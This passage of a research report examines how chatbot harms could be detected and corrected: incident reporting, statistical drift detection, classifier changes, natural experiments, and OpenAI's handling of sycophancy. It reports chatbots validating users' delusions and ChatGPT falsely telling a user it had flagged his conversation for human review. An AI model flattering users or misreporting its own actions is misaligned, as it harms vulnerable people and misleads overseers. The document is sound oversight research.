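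Gailmard and colleagues recommend mandatory reports from developers for a narrow set of severe events, and voluntary reports from anyone else for less severe ones. They note that Sentinel also began with a narrow list of events. They would protect companies from some penalties if they report promptly, because a company that fears a lawsuit has a reason not to look for harm. This seems like a sensible way to collect reports of deaths and security failures. It would do less to detect diffuse harm, which would be reported voluntarily, if at all.

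Dai and colleagues put more weight on what happens after people report, and they compare two American systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to reply. Academics have found worrying trends in the complaints, but as far as Dai and colleagues know, forwarding them has not led to wider enforcement or new laws. The government's vaccine database, VAERS, exists to find events that are unusually common across reports. For example, it helped show that the raised risk of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was limited to younger men. Doctors first noticed the cases one by one, and Dai and colleagues argue that an analysis by age and sex could have identified the affected group sooner.

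Dai and colleagues propose a mechanism for AI similar to drug side effect reporting, in which the public submits reports, someone analyzes them together, and certain results lead to action. The developer, a customer or an outsider could run it. A developer can change the product but may ignore bad news. An outsider is more independent but lacks usage data and often runs out of money. A customer is in between. For example, a hospital that buys an AI tool for writing up doctors' appointments can collect its doctors' corrections and press the supplier to fix recurring mistakes. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

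### What reports about AI have shown so far

The closest existing equivalent to a collection of side-effect reports comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 accounts that the group collected through an online form between August 2025 and February 2026. Pairs of clinicians judged that 102 (55%) described delusional beliefs, most often that the AI was conscious. In 50 of these, the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. Four of the 185 accounts described a death by suicide.

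Morrin and colleagues appropriately describe their results as preliminary signal detection, not evidence of cause or prevalence. The accounts came from people who wanted to report harm, and nobody verified them. ChatGPT appeared in 68% of them, but it is also the most widely used chatbot, so that figure doesn't show whether it is riskier than others. Deciding what counted as a case was also difficult. In 71% of accounts, the two raters agreed on whether delusions were present, and a third clinician settled the rest.

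Relatives and friends wrote 90 of the accounts. About 84% of these mentioned isolation, compared with about 31% of the accounts that people wrote about themselves. Relatives may write mainly about the most severe cases, but Morrin and colleagues also point out that people with delusions may not recognise what is happening to them. Patients can usually notice a drug side effect such as a rash themselves, but a chatbot register that accepted reports only from users would probably miss many of the people who most needed help.

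In most of the 86 dated accounts, the harm began between April and September 2025. OpenAI released its overly agreeable update and gave ChatGPT a memory of past conversations in April, so the timing could be a real signal. It could also reflect growth in users or news coverage. Articles about chatbot delusions appeared during those months, and people who read them may have been more likely to connect a relative's illness with a chatbot. The accounts can't separate these explanations.

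Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that any raw count of incidents reflects how readily people report, how many people use the product, and how often use leads to harm. For example, they had a language model search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm in American users or failed to discourage it. The model counted two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one of which was about OpenAI's estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking. When they removed duplicates and general reports from a similar database run by the OECD, they were left with harm to one person in 2024 and to four in 2025.

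To distinguish the three factors, they estimated the number of harmful conversations and the amount of use separately. They estimated that Americans sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot responded badly in about 2.4 million and 4 million of them, respectively. The total number of bad responses grew by two-thirds, while the rate per conversation fell from 60% to 33%.

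Separating the total from the rate is useful, but these estimates are weak. The share of bad responses came from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, and it was probably lower in ordinary ones. Mengesha and colleagues also assumed that 0.15% of users had such a conversation every week in both years, so the threefold rise comes entirely from growth in users. Their calculation gave only 59% weight to the conclusion that use was rising while harm per conversation fell. Better numbers would have to come from the companies. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), which tracks how types of incidents rise and decline, also depends on better reporting of exposure.

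*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* recommends that companies share borderline cases as well as confirmed harm. This would fill a gap in the Human Line data, which include no one who used a chatbot in the same way and stayed well. Drug assessors have a similar problem with spontaneous reports, and Sentinel solves it by also counting the patients who took the drug and did not have a heart attack.

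### Objections to the analogy

Reporting systems depend on someone noticing a harm and suspecting its cause, which users of the invented assistant would not do. Mengesha and colleagues accept that some harms are too diffuse, private or personal for incident reports, and they suggest using surveys and company data instead. Spontaneous reports also did little to reveal the harm from rofecoxib, even though the drug nearly doubled the risk of a dramatic event that doctors diagnose reliably.

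Making reporting free and easy could also make the data worse. Dai and colleagues expect some people to submit false reports, as happens when people flood a film or restaurant with bad reviews. Drug agencies receive many of their reports through doctors and manufacturers, who can add medical details, whereas a chatbot register would rely more on the public. Dai and colleagues see this as a reason to design the system carefully rather than do without one. Even informal complaints contain some information. In a separate analysis of posts on a ChatGPT forum, they found that descriptions of using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and that researchers could have noticed the change almost as it happened. The posts can't show how common such use was or whether the new model caused the increase.

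A more basic objection is that regulators judge a medicine's side effects against its purpose, and a general-purpose chatbot has no single purpose to weigh against its harms. Patients lost fairly little when Merck withdrew rofecoxib, because other painkillers also relieved pain. An assistant's habit of offering to make the next decision is harder to weigh, because it may weaken one person's judgement but help someone with dementia to live alone. A drug regulator can approve a medicine for one group of patients and warn another against it, because a doctor decides whether each patient should take it, but most people use a chatbot without anyone in that role.

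## Detecting slow change and effects outside the chat

Drug monitoring is best at finding large rises in rare events. A harm from a chatbot could instead grow by 1% a month for years, while the users, the chatbot and the measurement method also change.

Last year's rate is a fair baseline for such a rise only if nothing except the harm has changed since then. Four things can move a measured rate:

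| What changed | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The users | More lonely people start using the chatbot | Follow the same people over time |
| The model | A new version asks about feelings, so users mention loneliness more | Give the same messages to both versions |
| The classifier | An update makes it flag more borderline messages | Run both classifiers on the same conversations |
| The harm itself | The same people become lonelier | Measure loneliness outside the chat as well |

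### A rise of 1% a month

Suppose a company runs a perfect classifier on a random sample of a million conversations every month. In the first month, 0.1% of them (1,000) contain a warning sign. The true rate then rises by a relative 1% each month, so after a year it is about 0.113% (0.1% × 1.01¹²), or about 1,127 conversations in a sample of a million.

By chance alone, a count of about 1,000 varies between samples with a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32. The difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of √(1,000 + 1,000), or about 45. Dividing the observed difference by its standard deviation gives *z*, and analysts usually look for a value of at least 2:

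- One month against the next: z = 10 / 45 ≈ 0.2.
- The first month against the same month a year later: z = 127 / √(1,000 + 1,127) ≈ 2.8.

An analyst who compared each month only with the previous one would probably never notice the rise. At this pace the rate doubles in just under six years, and even after it has doubled, the expected z for a comparison of consecutive months is only 0.3.

Comparing the first month with the last ignores the 11 months between them. A straight line fitted to all 13 counts would have a slope with a z of about 4.4. Another way to use every month is a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 and which factories use for quality control. It adds up small deviations from the baseline:

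Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − K).

Here xₜ is the count in month *t*, μ₀ is the baseline count, and *K* is an allowance that keeps ordinary noise from piling up. The total never falls below zero, so a few good years can't hide a later rise. Analysts investigate when it passes a limit *H*. Common choices are half a standard deviation for K (16 conversations here) and five for H (158). If earlier data have established the baseline of 1,000, and each count is exactly as expected, the chart develops like this:

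| Month | Count above baseline | After subtracting K | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −6 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 30 | 14 | 18 |
| 4 | 41 | 25 | 43 |
| 5 | 51 | 35 | 78 |
| 6 | 62 | 46 | 124 |
| 7 | 72 | 56 | 180 |

The total passes 158 in the seventh month. If nothing had changed, this chart would give a false alarm about once in 900 months. A simpler rule, which raises an alarm when any single month is three standard deviations above the baseline, has a similar false alarm rate and would typically take a month or two longer here. The CUSUM chart has a much bigger advantage for small, lasting rises. It detects a 3% rise in about 10 months on average, compared with about 44 for the simpler rule.

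A slow rise is detectable in principle, and a larger sample makes it easier to detect. With ten million conversations a month, the comparison after a year would have a z-score of 8.7.

### When the classifier or the users change

A realistic classifier, with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, would flag 1,899 conversations in the first month and 2,013 a year later, reducing z from 2.8 to 1.8. A larger sample would solve that problem too. But if specificity fell from 99.90% to 99.89%, the classifier would flag about 100 more conversations a month, nearly as many as the 114 that the real rise added in a year. More data would only make this false rise look more certain, and a CUSUM chart would accumulate it along with the real one.

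Replacing a classifier can cause far larger shifts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how older and newer versions of three open language models scored the same research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. The newer Mistral model gave one identical score to 93% of the proposals in the main test, although it still wrote specific comments on each. Only the newer Gemma model was stricter, and that result was uncertain.

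A shift of 0.3 standard deviations in a classifier's scores would badly distort the measured rate of a rare warning sign. If the scores follow a bell curve and the classifier flags the top 0.1%, raising every score by 0.3 standard deviations increases the flagged share to 0.26%. If the real rate grew by 1% a month, it would take about eight years to rise that much. A shift of less than 0.04 standard deviations would match one year of that growth.

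Analysts may not know that their instrument has changed. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, noticed that "um" became oddly common in YouTube's transcripts from about May 2020. This was probably because YouTube had switched to a transcription model that writes such sounds down, not because speakers had started to hesitate more. The researchers therefore transcribed their main set of recordings themselves, using the same model for every year.

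Changes in who uses a chatbot can be just as misleading. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Simple factual questions fell from 62% to 49% of conversations, but most of the roughly 12,000 users they followed individually hardly changed. Trends across all users were about three times as large as those within individuals, because people who joined later behaved differently from the start. Someone looking only at the overall trend could mistake it for people learning to use the chatbot for harder tasks.

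The rate of a warning sign could rise in the same way, without anyone getting worse. If newcomers showed the sign at twice the usual rate and accounted for an eighth of all conversations, the overall rate would go from 0.1% to 0.1125%, almost exactly the year's rise in the example.

### Keeping the measurement constant

The simplest remedy is to freeze the classifier by using the same model and instructions every month. The company then has to keep an old model running, perhaps for years after its developer has withdrawn it. A frozen classifier can also become less accurate as slang changes or as a new chatbot writes in a different style. Fiedler's exam graders, for instance, made different errors on different models' answers.

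A company that switches to a better classifier can run it on stored conversations from earlier years and recalculate the whole series. This is the most direct solution, but it requires the old text. Without that text, the company can run the old and new classifiers on the current month's conversations and use the difference to link the two series, but errors accumulate with each replacement. If each link is off by about 2%, five replacements produce a typical error of about 4.5%, which is more than four months of the rise in the example.

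Fixed test conversations are a third option. In Li's *Who Drifted* (2026), a language model scores a product's replies and regularly rescores a set of old items that people have labelled. Changes in the product or its users can't affect the old items, so if their scores move, the scoring model must have changed. The system identified the cause correctly in all 60 runs with a real change of model version, and in 110 of 120 runs where Li instead gave the scoring model stricter instructions.

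Li also tested the common practice of running a significance test at the 5% level after every new observation, and it gave a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed. Li's method keeps a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and does not tend to grow unless something changes. If nothing changes, the measure has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the team checks it.

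The changes in Li's experiments were much larger than the ones that matter for a rare sign. If specificity fell by 0.01 percentage points, a set of 10,000 ordinary conversations would produce only one more false alarm, so the company would need at least 100,000. The company doesn't have to label them all. The text is identical each time, so an increase in flags beyond the usual variation between runs shows that the classifier has changed.

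The test conversations also have to resemble current ones. The newer Gemma model was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than its predecessor on Zhang and Yang's test items, but only 0.11 stricter on other proposals, and that smaller difference could be due to chance.

Deleting old data protects users from leaks and later misuse of their conversations, but it conflicts with keeping stored samples or fixed sets. Because old data had been deleted, Sharma and colleagues could look for past trends in disempowerment potential only in conversations that users had rated. A company could ask some users for permission to keep their conversations for several years. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, but the company could run every new classifier on the same text.

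### When nearly everyone uses AI

Even a well-measured rise may have nothing to do with AI. The natural comparison group is people who don't use AI, but they become harder to find as it spreads. Those who remain may be unusual in other ways, and AI may still affect them through colleagues, teachers and friends who use it. Researchers have therefore looked for situations in which some people temporarily have more access to AI than others.

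Companies often release a product to one group at a time, and those still waiting can serve as the comparison group. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) used such a staggered release to study 5,172 customer support agents. Access to an AI assistant increased the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15% on average. The comparison ends once everyone has the product, so detecting a harm that takes years to develop would require a very slow release.

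A company can also hold a feature back from people chosen at random. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports an experiment in which Alibaba gave an AI assistant to some of its customer service agents but not others. Agents with access did not always follow its suggestions, so the researchers estimated the effect of using it separately from the effect of having access. In a basic version of this calculation, suppose 60% of people with access to a feature use it, 10% of people without access use it anyway, and the groups' average loneliness differs by 0.05 points. The estimated effect on people who use the feature because they have access is 0.05 / (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.1 points.

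This would be the best test for the invented assistant. Its maker could remove the closing offer for a random 1% of users (a million people) and compare their judgement with other users' after a year. But the result would apply only to the offer, not to AI as a whole.

Outages cut off nearly all of a chatbot's users at once, usually without warning. Singapore Management University reports that its researchers found stock trading fell by roughly 10% of its average volume during ChatGPT outages. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) estimates a 5.6% fall in trading by small investors and reports no such fall in a placebo test. These results are good evidence that people rely on ChatGPT, but an outage of a few hours is too short for anyone to recover a skill or a friendship.

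A local ban can last longer. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 after the country's data protection authority intervened. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, and finds that the Italians' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. To check that such a result isn't just seasonal, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) repeats its analysis for April 2022, when there was no ban.

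Many Italians got around the block on ChatGPT, and *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) attributes the quick recovery in output to these workarounds. Workarounds make a ban's measured effect smaller than the effect of losing access. If losing ChatGPT reduced output by 10% but 40% of users kept their access, the average fall would be 6%.

Even when everyone has access to AI, researchers can compare activities that it affects to different degrees. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares courses in which ChatGPT could easily do students' work with courses in which it could not, before and after its release. According to the study, the technology, students' use of it and teachers' rules have all changed since then, so this comparison also becomes harder to interpret over time.

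Most of these studies measure output at work or in markets, which employers, websites and stock exchanges already record. The same designs could reveal a slow loss of judgement or friendship only if someone measured those outcomes too.

### Skills without the AI

Colonoscopy is one field with such measurements. Doctors look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer, and hospitals record how often they find one. The 6% figure in the *International AI Safety Report* comes from a clinical study in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes the study, which compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced an AI detection tool. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after, a fall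 of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth.

The tool's records could not have revealed the fall, because the doctors had the tool switched off. But the study was not randomized, so the fall could reflect the season, a longer trend or a change in the patients. For example, if doctors used the AI for the patients most likely to have growths, the remaining patients would have fewer growths.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI tool. They counted the procedures in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

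| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the tool was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Skills may therefore decline during use and recover afterwards.

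The studies may also conflict less than they seem to. In Poland, the odds of finding a growth after the tool's introduction were 0.69 times the earlier odds (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegians, the interval was 0.76 to 1.12, so a moderate loss of skill would fit both results. The Norwegian measure also would not detect a decline in finding small growths.

Time also complicates the results for the less experienced group, who had been in the study for an average of about seven months during the first phase and nearly two years during the last. If they would have improved considerably without AI, a steady detection rate could hide a loss. Three of them also did only 14 to 25 procedures each in the last phase. A control group that never used the tool would have helped with both studies.

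### Shared words and opinions

If millions of people talk to the same chatbot, they may start to sound alike. "Delve", a word early ChatGPT models used unusually often, became more common in scientific abstracts and peer reviews soon after ChatGPT's release. But ChatGPT may have written that text, so the increase doesn't show that scientists had adopted the word.

Yakura and colleagues therefore studied speech. They used software to select 824,634 podcast episodes that sounded unscripted, and had GPT models edit texts from before ChatGPT's release to find words the models use more often than people do. For each of these words, they built a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT does not use unusually often, whose combined frequency had matched that of the word before the release. The difference between the two frequencies after the release is an estimate of ChatGPT's effect.

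Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcasts than its synthetic control predicted (95% interval 22% to 63%). In a sample covering all subjects, the rise was only about 9%. Of the 36 words the models favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. The rise did not appear when the researchers repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates, which is good evidence against a trend already under way.

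They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". Afterwards, people described new pictures aloud without the chatbot, using its word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Only 15 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

Together, the two results are strong evidence that chatbots influence how people speak. They don't show how much of the change in podcasts came from talking to ChatGPT and how much came from hearing or reading other people who had. The podcasts are all in English, and their hosts may not speak like everyone else. ChatGPT may also have affected the use of the control words. The words that ChatGPT avoids did not become less common, so the study is better evidence of influence than of speech becoming more uniform.

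"Delve" also shows how quickly a warning sign can stop working. Its use fell from mid-2024, after people began to recognise it as a mark of AI writing and newer models began to use it less. By the last six months of data, it was 35% below its expected level in the general sample. Comparing only 2022 with 2026 would suggest that ChatGPT had made people say it less.

The evidence that opinions are converging is weaker. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* argues that ChatGPT leads small investors to trade alike. Trading falls during ChatGPT outages, which shows that some of them use it, but they could be using it to reach different conclusions. To show convergence, researchers would have to compare how much investors' trades or forecasts vary with and without access. One company's logs can show that its model gave many people similar answers, but not what those people would otherwise have believed.

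### Other people and other chatbots

Chatbots can affect people who never use them. Programmers used to ask many questions on Stack Overflow, a public website where anyone can read the answers. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. They estimate that ChatGPT's release reduced weekly posts on Stack Overflow by 16%.

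OpenAI's logs would contain the questions that people asked ChatGPT instead of posting on Stack Overflow, but they wouldn't show how many public answers went unwritten as a result. The 16% estimate depends on the Russian and Chinese forums showing what would have happened to Stack Overflow without ChatGPT, and an unrelated event in either country could have affected their traffic. If some of their users reached ChatGPT anyway, the true effect would be larger than 16%. The number of posts also doesn't show how many people looked for an answer and failed to find one.

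People who use several chatbots create a different gap in the data. Suppose someone brings ten decisions a week to the invented assistant in January, but by December brings seven to it and six to a competitor. The first company's records show a 30% fall in reliance, although the person's total use of chatbots for decisions has risen by 30%. The competitor sees a new customer and has no record of their earlier use.

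One company's rates can't fill this gap because chatbots behave differently and attract different people, as Sharma and colleagues note. Yakura and colleagues were able to link changes in speech to ChatGPT partly because a single model dominated the market for about 18 months. Use is now spread over many models, so a similar change would be harder to attribute to any one of them. To measure a person's total reliance on AI, researchers would need surveys, volunteers who let software record their use of every chatbot, or companies willing to combine their data.

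## Who sees a signal and whether it leads to correction

Even a well-measured rise in a harm gets corrected only if someone sees the signal, believes it, has a reason to act and can reverse the cause. A company might see more signs of dependence but attribute the increase to a new classifier, or it might believe the figures but decide that a remedy would drive away too many users.

### The timing condition

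The chain also has to finish before the harm becomes entrenched, meaning hard to undo even after the cause is gone. Counting from the start of the harm, the condition is:

time to detect + time to decide + time to reverse < time until the harm is entrenched.

Suppose the invented assistant's closing offers make a warning sign 1% more common each month. A CUSUM chart would detect the increase in about seven months. If the company then takes three months to decide what to do and two to retrain the model, the correction comes a year after the increase began. That is soon enough if people can still recover their old habits after 18 months, but too late if they can no longer do so after nine.

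People will differ in how quickly they reach that point. If half the affected users reach it within a year, with the same fraction of those remaining reaching it each month, a correction that takes a year comes too late for half of them. One that takes six months comes too late for about 29% (1 − 0.5^(6/12)).

Stronger evidence takes longer to collect. In the same example, a straight line fitted to the monthly counts would typically reach a z of 2 after about 8 months and a z of 4 after about 12. Whether to wait the extra four months depends on the remedy. Removing a closing offer takes little work and is easy to undo, so a company could reasonably do it on weak evidence. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use for work would justify a longer wait.

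### Five days in April 2025

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how quickly a signal of harm can lead to correction. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

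OpenAI's standard tests before release looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, also reports that people in the A/B test were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day. OpenAI therefore had aggregate usage data before the release, but the worse version did better on it. The metrics measured what people liked, which is also why users gave above-average ratings to Claude conversations that could distort their beliefs. A test for sycophancy would have been more relevant,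 and it was feasible because Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night, began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. OpenAI could act this quickly because users complained loudly from the start and it still had an older version to restore. If the same change had happened gradually over two years, users might not have noticed it, and OpenAI would have had no recent version without the fault.

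The correction was also incomplete. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, Altman and other executives had received a series of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails, but OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, not for signs of distress. OpenAI did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August, about five months after the emails.

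During 2025 the Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases show that the slower correction could have mattered more than the fast one, though a count can't establish how many of the crises the model's manner caused.

According to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's own affective-use study with MIT also led its safety researchers to suggest, early on, nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. Some employees considered the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the company set the idea aside for months. Their doubts had some basis, because participants had chosen how long to use ChatGPT. But a reminder to take a break is a small change that didn't require proof that long sessions cause harm.

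### Allan Brooks and the unused classifiers

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over roughly three weeks in May 2025, after OpenAI withdrew the April update. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) recounts how ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. Google's Gemini chatbot helped him realise that this was false.

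Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed the whole transcript with Brooks's permission. Months after the conversation, he ran it through safety classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that the classifiers repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. According to Futurism, more than 85% of the messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique.

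*Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* notes that the percentages come from a sample of 200 messages. The sampling error is therefore only about 5 percentage points. The lack of a baseline is a bigger problem. If the agreement classifier also flagged half of all replies in ordinary conversations, 85% would be much less striking. Even so, Adler's analysis is good evidence that OpenAI had tools that could have drawn attention to the conversation, but it doesn't show that the company was running them on Brooks's messages at the time. Adler told Nolan that the signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

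Brooks then tried to report the problem himself. ChatGPT told him that it had marked the conversation for human review, which it cannot do. When he wrote to OpenAI's support team about severe psychological harm, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. The second was a general message about chatbot errors, and a third exchange was no more helpful. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

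A monthly count of flagged conversations would have been too slow to help Brooks, whose crisis lasted weeks. He needed an alert about his own conversation, and such alerts take a lot of staff time because a person has to examine each one. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small team that reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to hurt others, and that can ban accounts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review.

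OpenAI's 2025 estimates imply that about 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning. If reviewers worked 40 hours a week and spent five minutes on each person, OpenAI would need about 2,500 of them for this group alone. An aggregate count needs people to check only a sample, and it can prompt a change to the model that helps everyone, but it does little for a person who is already in trouble.

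### Who measured the improvement

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that after new training its model gave fewer undesired responses in sensitive conversations. It estimated reductions of 65% for psychosis and mania, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance on ChatGPT, compared with the GPT-5 model of August 2025. OpenAI defined the desired behaviour, built the measurements and applied them to its own traffic.

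As a second check, clinicians from OpenAI's own network of experts rated replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than from GPT-4o. Some of these clinicians had helped write ideal responses. The two sets of figures can't be compared directly, because they use different conversations and compare against different earlier models.

A percentage reduction also doesn't show how much of the problem remains. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate in its traffic, so a 65% fall could have taken the share of undesired responses from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. Georgetown Law (2025) criticises the company for not describing its methods in detail, explaining why it chose these categories over others such as drug addiction, or committing to regular updates.

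Outside tests support the finding that the model improved, but not the size of the improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the charity Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems but unable to detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found a significant improvement, except in replies to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

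*DelusionEval* tests how each model replies to 589 conversation histories taken from real transcripts of 18 people who reported psychological harm. Some behaviours linked to delusions are less common in newer and larger models, but their rates remain high, and newer models are not better in every category.

OpenAI has since tried to correct for risks that build up over several conversations. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry relevant facts from one conversation to a later one for a limited time. In the company's own tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The summaries don't cover slow changes such as growing dependence.

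### When users want the old model back

A company can replace a model within a day, but its users may object. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days and did not remove it from ChatGPT until February 2026. The interviewer in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next* began with this reaction because he thought it revealed a lot about how people feel about AI.

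The protests are evidence that reversal can take months even when the technical part takes hours. They are weaker evidence that harm had become entrenched, because both people who had grown dependent on GPT-4o and people who just liked its writing would have wanted it back. Nobody knows how many of those who complained were worse off with GPT-4o, or how quickly they got used to the new model.

The loss of users also gave OpenAI a reason to reverse course. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025. He told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says that it aims for healthy engagement and that people come back because ChatGPT is useful. That may be true, but a company with a target for user growth will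 find it harder to act on a signal when the fix makes the product less appealing.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups studied the company's usage data: labs at Stanford and Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group chose its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The groups could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which could review their work only for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that would help people break its rules.

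The groups received only clusters and totals. Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, ran the analysis itself and reviewed every cluster before sharing it. It removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, mostly to hide how people had got around its safeguards. Anthropic has published the outputs the groups received, so others can check the groups' conclusions against the clusters, but they can't check whether the clusters match the conversations.

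The work started in February, and Anthropic published the first results in August, before two of the groups had finished their write-ups. Six months is slow for a warning system, although a second round might be faster. Early results from Oxford indicate that people were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. Each study covered a single short period, so none could track slow changes in the same people.

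Other researchers get the data from users instead. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on ChatGPT conversations from a panel of 73,852 people in the United States who agreed to share them. The published figures cover 3.4 million conversations that 65,689 adults had between July 2025 and June 2026. The researchers don't need OpenAI's permission, and they can compare groups such as mothers and fathers. In one working paper, they found that users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of conversations about politics, though people may check answers elsewhere.

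The panel is large, but still small for tracking rare signs. If its adult members were like ChatGPT users in general and all used ChatGPT every week, about 99 of them would show signs of heightened emotional attachment each week, based on OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%. That number would vary by about 10 from week to week by chance, so it would take many weeks to establish a 10% rise. People who agree to share a year of conversations may also have less to hide than other users.

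Journalists and courts can obtain evidence that no sample of conversations contains. Interviews could reveal that testers had doubts about the April update or that OpenAI set aside the break reminder, which usage data could not have shown. However, employees' memories and motives may bias what they say. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* that several US states have subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of its users. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over records, but the states' investigation began after people had reported harm.

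| Access | What outsiders can check | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot | Patterns in real traffic, using their own questions | Labels against the text, or changes in the same people |
| Rutgers panel | A year of conversations from known people, without the company's permission | Whether the panel resembles all users, or how the company tests versions |
| *DelusionEval* | How new models respond to real conversations that went wrong | How common such conversations are |
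| Reporting on OpenAI | What employees knew and why the company acted or didn't | Rates across all users |
| Subpoenas | Records that the company would not publish | Harms that nobody has suspected |

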